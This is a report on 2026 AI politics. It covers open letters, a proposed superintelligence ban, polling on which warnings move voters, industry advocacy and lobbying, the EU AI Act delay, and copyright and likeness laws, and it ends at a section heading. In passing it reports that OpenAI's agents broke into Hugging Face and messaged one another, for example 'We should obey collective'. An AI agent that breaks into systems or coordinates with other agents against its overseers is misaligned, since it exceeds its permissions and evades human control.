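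Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called the letter the most important in years and explained why its wording was so mild. The signatories asked for preparation, wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, and never spelled out the threat to human existence, so people with quite different views of the danger could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants far stronger action, thought the wider support did not justify the mild wording. He objected that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean fixing today's security failures, when many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. He added that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, someone would close it.

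Support varied by company. Andrew Trask compared signatures with LinkedIn headcounts and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's (quoted by Mowshowitz). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Some critics say that pacing would benefit Anthropic commercially. A few days earlier, another open letter had defended open-weight models. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI signed it, while Anthropic did not and published its own position.

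On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, included messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, among them "We should obey collective". Sanders also quoted past promises by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to stop if their models became too dangerous.

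The release describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". The bill's summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, covering any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In March he had already drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. The bill's first finding gives public warnings as a reason for the measure, stating that leading experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences from unchecked AI. Few in Congress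 have embraced Sanders's remedy.

On 4 September the lead legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called the same incidents a "warning shot" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They addressed the laboratories directly and argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Four days later Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Coxon told Axios he had left two months before any of his shares vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value. Evan Hubinger,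 who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had raised a problem without saying what anyone should do about it. In Kingdon's terms, Coxon had supplied a problem but no proposal, though other people had proposals ready.

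The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI published an essay in which Lehane declared the AI policy window open and urged Congress to pass safety requirements before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, on organisations that assess AI risks, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously withheld support from some of them, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI could win credit for supporting them when only Governor Gavin Newsom's decision remained.

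Lehane was right that many people now recognised the problem and that several proposals were available, but national politics was less favourable. The Trump administration was attacking effective altruists online, as Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, and Congress has still passed no comprehensive AI law. Elections can change the political part of Kingdon's model, and in September the midterms were less than two months away, though President Trump would keep his veto whoever won.

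### Which warnings move the public

Legislators have another reason to neglect extinction, since voters seldom press them on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, note that about 60% of people in various polls say they worry about losing control of AI. Yet when the Seismic Foundation, where two of the authors work, surveyed people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

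Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which warnings would make people act. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate every message as important.

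Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children came close behind and were the most consistent, with all three doing well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their breakdown it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

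Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations on AI. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the 2023 statement came out and stayed very low afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

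The scores are relative, so a theme can come last of six and still persuade plenty of people. Respondents only said what would move them, and nobody checked whether they then acted. In focus groups, for example, people cared a great deal about AI taking their work, but they rarely connected it with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey also took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, and extinction may sound less abstract now. Coxon's post has had over 150 million views, by Forlini's count, but people can view a post without supporting it or acting on it.

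Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They therefore have an interest in concluding that a well-designed campaign would work. Their result on extinction deserves more trust, because they say warnings of extinction persuaded them, and they would presumably have liked those warnings to do better.

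Their strategy is to start with harms people already fear and get rules that also guard against catastrophe. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that it could instead end with age limits on chatbots, or that opponents could dismiss the effort as moral panic or regulatory overreach. SB 1119, the California bill on children and companion chatbots that Lehane endorsed, includes independent audits as well as parental controls, but the audits concern children's safety and wouldn't examine whether a model could escape its developer's control.

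### Safety groups turn to jobs and children

Some safety groups already campaign this way. The Alliance for Secure AI tracks job losses linked to AI, which gives reporters and legislators a running total to cite, while no one can yet measure the risk of extinction. Public First Action, an advocacy group, presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech". Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* notes that the group's only disclosed donor at the time, Anthropic, was itself a technology company worth $380 billion.

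Groups that don't focus on extinction also campaign on the same themes. The Alliance for a Better Future, which started in March 2026, planned to spend at least $10 million that year on the concerns of parents and workers, according to *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026). Its first video used testimony to Congress from parents whose children were harmed after talking to AI chatbots. Its policy council includes people from the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance, which are both conservative.

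A safety group gains allies by campaigning on present harms, but those allies may want less than it does. A parent who wants chatbots to stop encouraging self-harm could be satisfied with a law that doesn't regulate the training of frontier models. Experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi suggest that warnings about extinction don't draw concern away from present harms.

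### Build American AI

The industry has a similar difficulty, since few voters have strong feelings about federal preemption. Build American AI, the non-profit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, was created to make voters care about the issue. At its launch, the organisers planned to spend at least $10 million on issue advertisements by spring, while the super PAC concentrated on candidates, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

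On 24 November 2025 the network announced a $10 million campaign for a "uniform" national AI policy that would override state laws. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), citing CNBC, reported that the network planned television and online advertisements and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in a single week. President Trump had already called for a single federal standard the previous Tuesday, and the group's director, Nathan Leamer, had posted a picture of himself at the White House that day. Since the president already supported the policy, the campaign's purpose was to show Congress that the public agreed with him.

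The group's supporter count is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. Transformer found from Google and Meta data that by early March 2026 the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to leave their contact details. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, which comes to roughly a dollar a name. The advertisements asked people to help America "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home. One told viewers that "Congress must act now" without saying what a national standard should contain, so some people may have thought they were asking for stricter regulation. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, called the list "vaporware".

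A list like this can still be useful. Transformer compares it with Stand With Crypto, a group created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that graded candidates and organised visits to Congress. Politicians and reporters could then talk about "crypto voters" as well as crypto executives. Transformer notes that many people credit that strategy to Chris Lehane, who years later wrote OpenAI's essay on the policy window.

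Build American AI also paid social media influencers. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarised a WIRED investigation, they at first praised American AI in posts about family life and productivity, and some posts were labelled as advertising without making clear who had paid. Marketing agencies later offered money for warnings about China. The Insider, a Russian news site that also covered the investigation, put the offer at $5,000 for a TikTok video. In a sample script, the speaker worries that China could get her children's personal data and take American jobs. OpenAI, whose president gives to Leading the Future as an individual, told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Build American AI and had not funded the group.

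Both sides appeal to fears about jobs and children in their advertising, but safety campaigners blame AI companies while Build American AI blames China.

By August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million, more than the $40 million Anthropic had given Public First Action. It was starting to spend the money on a data-centre campaign of advertising, local organising and research in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Its message had moved close to that of residents who oppose construction, with promises to protect families, communities and the environment. The group even praised Texas governor Greg Abbott for making companies pay for what they consume, although he had been criticising data centres for weeks and had paused new grid approvals pending an audit.

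## Lobbying by AI companies and their trade associations

AI companies advertise to win over voters, who may then pressure their representatives. They also pay lobbyists to speak to officials directly, and federal law requires them to report part of this spending. Most estimates of the industry's influence start from these reports, which contain less information than people often assume.

### What a disclosure form records

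The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires quarterly reports that name the individual lobbyists and sort their work into broad categories such as taxes or defence. There is no category for AI, so filers choose another one and mention AI in a free-text field.

cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, works through a Microsoft filing from the end of 2024. Microsoft paid $60,000 to West Front Strategies, whose three lobbyists included a former aide to the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell and a Democrat who had worked for Amy Klobuchar. A single entry on the form covers AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law on websites' liability for what users post. Nobody outside can tell how much of the $60,000 paid for work on AI.

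Companies that report lobbying on the same subject can want opposite things. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, and Anthropic both reported lobbying on export controls in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic has called for tighter limits.

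Lobbying disclosures omit some spending on influence. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, the defence company TurbineOne hired Forbes Tate Partners for advice on how to present its AI work in Washington, but the fees stay private because Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for it.

Even the totals are hard to compare, because companies may choose between two legal definitions of lobbying. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition, which also counts lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition, which excludes both.

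### One federal lobbyist in four

The advocacy group Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, published the most detailed count of AI lobbyists in February 2026. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House disclosure data from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported work on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 11% in 2022.

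Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. This captures growth in the number of clients each lobbyist serves, which a count of people misses. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Companies and corporate trade associations accounted for 82% of them, and non-corporate clients such as unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, had the most AI lobbyists, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55 and a16z 42.

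Tanglis and O'Grady say that these lobbyists work on many subjects. Someone who mentioned AI on one form in 2025 counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else, and the Chamber's 91 lobbyists certainly did not spend the year on AI. The search terms also bring in people who represent electricity companies or makers of self-driving vehicles, though 90% of the lobbyists had named AI itself, which limits this problem. The count also misses any company that lobbied for data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure" on its form.

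The 82% also covers companies with conflicting interests. Tanglis and O'Grady's list of the 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists includes Walmart, Netflix, the American Hospital Association and the medical device maker Medtronic, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Many of these clients buy AI or worry about its effect on their business. Record labels and AI developers both count as corporate, although they want opposite things from copyright law. The figure shows that officials hear far more from business than from anyone else, but not how much they hear from people who oppose AI regulation.

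Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge of lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their count of lobbyists can't establish that, because Congress fails to pass most bills, including many on subjects with few lobbyists.

### What the companies spend

The newest lobbying filings cover July to September 2026. Meta again spent more than any other large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). The previous quarter's figures come from *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns for political reform.

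| Company | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

The Project On Government Oversight, the watchdog group that criticised Horizon's fellowships, put the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million. The companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

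Three years earlier, Meta was spending $5.1 million a quarter, while Anthropic had just registered to lobby and spent at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Anthropic's spending has since grown about fortyfold and Meta's modestly. Meta's larger sum also covers older disputes over content moderation, privacy and digital taxes, so comparing totals exaggerates its lobbying on AI.

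In 2025, a16z paid outside lobbyists $1 million, more than three times what it paid the year before. Bloomberg Government's analysis leaves out anything the firm spent on its own staff. It also can't measure the value of co-founder Marc Andreessen's access to President Trump, whom he advises.

Lobbying is a fairly small part of what these companies spend on politics. Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, a seventh of what it has given Public First Action.

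Technology trade associations report spending less on lobbying than their largest members do. TechNet spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and NetChoice spent $60,000. But an association lets rivals share the cost of a common request without any one company having to make it in its own name. OpenAI and Anthropic, which disagree on many issues, both belong to the Data Center Coalition, whose lobbyists approached the White House about data centres in 2025.

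### What a large lobbying team can do

Hall and Deardorff's idea that lobbyists give legislators free labour applies to companies as well as to fellowship programmes, and companies can supply far more of that labour. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had 324 lobbyists between them, according to Issue One. That is about three for every five members of Congress. That many lobbyists can keep in touch with most of the offices that matter to a bill and return each time the draft changes. Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in that quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

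Many of these lobbyists used to work in the offices they now lobby, so they know which aide writes the first draft of a bill and when it is still easy to change. Tony Samp, who runs AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus and worked for Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the senators who prepared AI legislation in 2023. OpenAI is a client of the firm. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found that former staff of the House Judiciary Committee, which deals with copyright and antitrust, ran or co-founded several of the firms most dependent on AI clients.

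Lobbyists also bring technical knowledge that a lawmaker's office lacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI lobbied Congress, the White House and two departments on how to test its most advanced models for cybersecurity risks. Few people outside the company knew as much about those models. Lobbyists may also offer wording for a bill. The office can reject it, but a tired aide may well find it easier to edit a company's paragraph than to write one.

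Smaller groups can do each of these things, but less often. According to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, organisations that work on AI risk or civil rights typically spend in the low six figures a year on lobbying, while a large defence company may spend millions. A civil rights group may get a meeting but not hear about the next draft until it's too late to object.

Lobbyists defend this work as informing officials, and that defence has some force, since a legislator who never spoke to developers would probably write unworkable rules. Lobbyists also inform their clients about the government. More than 100 organisations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in early 2026, and Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, found that many had no particular bill in mind. Some wanted to sell software to the government, and others were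 paying to learn what Washington was about to do. Still, the information officials get from lobbyists depends on who can afford to keep supplying it.

### Comments on proposed rules

Federal agencies fill in the details of laws by writing rules. They generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before finishing the rule. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering ideas. Most comments are public, so researchers can see what companies tell officials in writing, but not what they say in meetings.

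The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced participants can gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than others can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in the 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. The proposals and requests came from ten agencies, and each had led to an official response such as a report or guidance. The team removed attachments under two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and a few other files, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant because longer comments cite more.

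Companies cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation, though individuals cited even fewer. Universities cited 2.4 times as many as companies, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies about 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Companies mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did.

Trade associations cited laws and court decisions more than three times as often as companies did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies describing their own experience and associations making the legal case.

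Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work. More than half did so at least once, but 38 organisations produced 55% of these citations. Those organisations were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so self-citation was more a habit of particular organisations than of industry.

These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research, at least in their comments, but they don't show that companies have little influence. A company that can meet officials has less need to cite research in a comment, and Tran and colleagues note industry's large advantage in lobbying, the press and congressional testimony. They call civil society groups "honest brokers" because the groups cite many kinds of sources. That is generous, since a group can do so in support of one fixed conclusion, and the study did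 not record what each comment asked for.

The team also could not measure whether the citations changed any rule, because many of the proposals never became rules. Earlier research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they referred to a comment. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

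### OpenAI and the European AI Act

A company can support regulation in public while its staff ask officials for weaker rules. A well-known example concerns the EU's AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The next month TIME published documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In one, sent to European officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI said it had commented on the draft AI Act because EU policymakers had asked it to. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as high-risk and gave their developers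 a shorter list of duties.

The two positions are less contradictory than they appear, because Altman wanted licences for models more capable than most of those then in use, and OpenAI could consistently think that GPT-3 fell well below that line. The paper also came eight months before the testimony. But a voter who had heard only the testimony would not have known that the company was asking for less regulation of the products it was selling.

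Henshall (2024), also writing in TIME, described a wider pattern in Washington, where many technology companies said publicly that they were open to regulation but tended to argue privately for permissive or voluntary rules. The White House produced a voluntary arrangement on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised to police themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, according to Infobae. Trump called the deal morally binding, but that gives no agency the power to enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic also say they want mandatory federal rules, but their disclosure forms aren't enough to determine how hard they press for them in private.

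### The campaign to delay the Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, with most of its duties for high-risk systems due to start on 2 August 2026. In June 2025 the European arm of CCIA, a technology trade association, urged EU leaders to pause the Act. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". A European Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause.

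On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay anyway, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the package in June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The duties for systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement moved to December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys moved to August 2028.

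The companies therefore got most of the time they had asked for, but frontier developers such as OpenAI still have to meet the rules for general-purpose models on the original schedule. The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office new powers to investigate companies and to fine them up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues. The delayed rules were largely meant to protect people from harm that AI systems can already cause, for example when software unfairly rejects a job applicant.

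Lawmakers also undid parts of the Commission's proposal. The Commission had wanted to drop the requirement that companies make sure their staff understand the AI they use, but lawmakers kept a softer version, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to detect bias and, at Parliament's initiative, added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

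It is hard to say how much the companies contributed to the delay. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* lists industry complaints among the reasons for the amendments, but also mentions that EU countries were late to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and that the technical standards for companies weren't ready. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that national governments shared these concerns. The Commission might therefore have needed a delay even if no company had asked for one.

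The changes disappointed some critics of the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed most of those demands without reducing them.

### Wins and losses in Washington

American companies have a mixed record too. Late in 2025 Nvidia won the Trump administration's approval to sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the annual defence bill. Nvidia had lobbied for both decisions. But the industry's biggest legislative request that year, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, failed in the Senate.

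High lobbying spending can also reflect trouble with the government rather than influence over it. Anthropic hired three more lobbying firms in early 2026, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump, while the administration was moving to designate the company a national security threat. Anthropic spent a record amount on lobbying in the second quarter, but the Commerce Department still made it suspend access to its newest models in June.

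Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. This is an exaggeration, as Anthropic's donations to Public First Action show. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, told the Financial Times in July 2026 that the industry had clearly lost the fight over state laws, but that little else had changed in regulation and the companies had had a good quarter. She believes lobbying is why Washington sends companies soft signals instead of writing enforceable rules, according to the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026). She may be right, though the administration had promised light regulation from the start and might have delivered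 it without much lobbying.

The same article quotes Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, who says that even written federal policy on AI now looks more like letters to single companies than rules for everyone. This makes lobbyists more valuable, because an agency usually has to invite public comments before it issues a general rule. A decision about one company can depend on a few private conversations, as with the restriction on Anthropic.

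## Copyright holders and trade unions

Record labels, film studios, songwriters and unions also lobby on AI, mostly with less money than technology companies. They have won some laws and contracts, while the far larger number of people who use AI have almost no organised voice in these disputes. The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation for such outcomes in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

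Olson argued that a shared interest isn't enough to make people act together. A favourable law benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to get it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker in a small group, where one member's share of the benefit can exceed the cost of the whole campaign.

As an invented example, suppose a law would make AI companies pay $100 million a year to each of three record companies. Complying costs another $100 million, and the AI companies pass the whole $400 million on to 100 million users, at $4 each. If a campaign for the law costs $10 million, any one of the record companies could fund it alone and still be $90 million ahead after a year. A user who spends an evening fighting the law stands to save $4, and one letter almost certainly won't change the result. So the law may well pass, although users lose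 $100 million more than the record companies gain.

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson thought they did so by offering members some benefit besides lobbying, or by making membership compulsory, and then paid for lobbying out of the proceeds, as a by-product. Songwriters join the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) to collect royalties for public performances of their songs. Workers join a union mainly for what it wins from their employer.

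Frontier developers are also a small group with a great deal at stake, so when copyright holders want money from them, both sides are well organised and Olson's argument gives no reason to expect either to win. Copyright holders should do better when they ask for rules that cost developers little, and in the United States they have.

### What the music industry spends

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade association, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as a16z did, according to Bloomberg Government. ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more than Apple, Anthropic or the chipmaker AMD did. Including its own staff, the RIAA spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, and the film studios' Motion Picture Association spent $690,000, according to Axios' *Meta tops big tech lobbying spending* (2025). Anthropic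 spent about as much in the second quarter of 2026 as the RIAA had a year earlier.

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Legis1 found that ASCAP's filings named no bill and mostly described the subject as performance rights. The sums are also small compared with the technology industry's spending. Technology, AI and social media companies spent nearly $330,000 on lobbying for each day Congress was in session in 2025, according to Issue One figures reported by Raw Story, so the RIAA's $1.9 million equals about six session days of their spending.

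Many members of Congress would like to meet musicians and actors, which gives these groups an advantage that lobbying totals don't measure. In 2026 the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, took winners and nominees to see 40 members of Congress in one day, according to its *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

### Control of voices and faces

Tennessee passed the first major state law on AI imitations of voices. Governor Bill Lee signed the ELVIS Act, short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security, in March 2024, after both chambers approved it unanimously. It added the voice to a 1984 law that protected a person's name, photograph and likeness. People can sue anyone who publishes an imitation of their voice without permission or distributes a tool whose main purpose is to make such imitations. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist it has under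 exclusive contract.

The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationally. The 2026 bill is the fourth version, after a draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Everyone, famous or not, could authorise or refuse the use of their voice or visual likeness in a digital replica. They could license the right but not sell it outright while alive, and it could last up to 70 years after their death. An online service that received a proper notice would have to remove the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible. It would not have to search for replicas, and people could challenge a notice through a new procedure, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026).

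SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, gathered 16,000 signatures for an open letter supporting the NO FAKES Act (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). Two days later, on 18 June, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously. Google, OpenAI and IBM also support it, according to TheWrap's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*. Their support is easier to understand given that the bill creates no right to payment for training data and doesn't require a service that removes replicas on request to monitor everything its users post.

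On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the vote but lets any one senator block a bill by objecting. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for it in committee. He argued that it might apply to satire, such as material from The Onion, or to the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Olson's theory can help explain how the bill gained so many supporters, but their number didn't matter under this procedure. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

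### Payment for training data

Writers, musicians and publishers also want AI companies to ask permission before training on their work, pay for it, and disclose what they have used. Disclosure comes first in practice, because an author who can't find out whether a company copied her book has little chance of suing. The bipartisan TRAIN Act would let copyright holders see training records to check whether their work was used. SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild have endorsed it, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). Other bills would go further and make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. None has become law.

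American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In March 2026 the White House adopted their view in a framework for AI legislation, stating that training on copyrighted material does not break copyright law. It acknowledged that others disagree and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright holders negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law, as long as licensing stayed voluntary. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI against The New York Times.

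This was a setback for the RIAA. Its chief executive, Mitch Glazier, had told Bloomberg Government that the administration went through "a grand evolution" on the association's issues between May and December 2025. The framework gave the music industry something by recommending protections for people's voices and likenesses, but the president sided with the developers on the question worth the most money.

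Copyright holders have had more success in court. Bloomberg Government counted at least 41 lawsuits against AI companies over training. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, so the settlement didn't establish a right to payment for training.

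Leaving the matter to judges lets developers go on training in the meantime but exposes them to a large bill if they lose, because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. Giella, drawing on a November 2026 report by Congress's research service, lists alternatives for the next Congress, including voluntary licences, collective licensing organisations like those in music, compulsory licences and a right for creators to opt out.

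### The British dispute

Britain has no general fair use doctrine, so a developer usually needs permission to train a commercial model there on copyrighted work. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception that would allow training unless the copyright owner had opted out. Artists and publishers objected that owners would have to police every use of their work themselves. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords without a party, proposed using the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mainly with data sharing and digital identity, to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they used.

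The Lords repeatedly backed versions of her amendment in May and June 2025, but the elected House of Commons removed it each time. Hundreds of musicians and writers supported her, and Elton John called ministers "absolute losers". The Lords gave way, and the bill became law on 19 June without the disclosure duty. The Act required the government only to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. When the report came out in March 2026, the government no longer had a preferred option and left copyright law unchanged.

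Kidron's supporters lost the vote but helped stop the exception they feared. Delay suits British copyright holders because existing law favours them, while in the United States it mostly suits developers. The British advantage is limited because a company can train its model in another country and then offer it to British customers.

The argument has since moved to digital replicas. More than 5,000 members of the actors' union Equity, including Judi Dench and Ian McKellen, signed a letter asking for legal control over AI copies of their faces and voices. UK ministers promised a consultation by the end of 2026 but haven't committed to a new right, according to Biometric Update's *UK performers seek right to challenge unauthorized deepfakes of their likeness*. Denmark is closer to legislating, and its parliament scheduled a third reading of a replica bill for 3 December.

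### What unions want from employers

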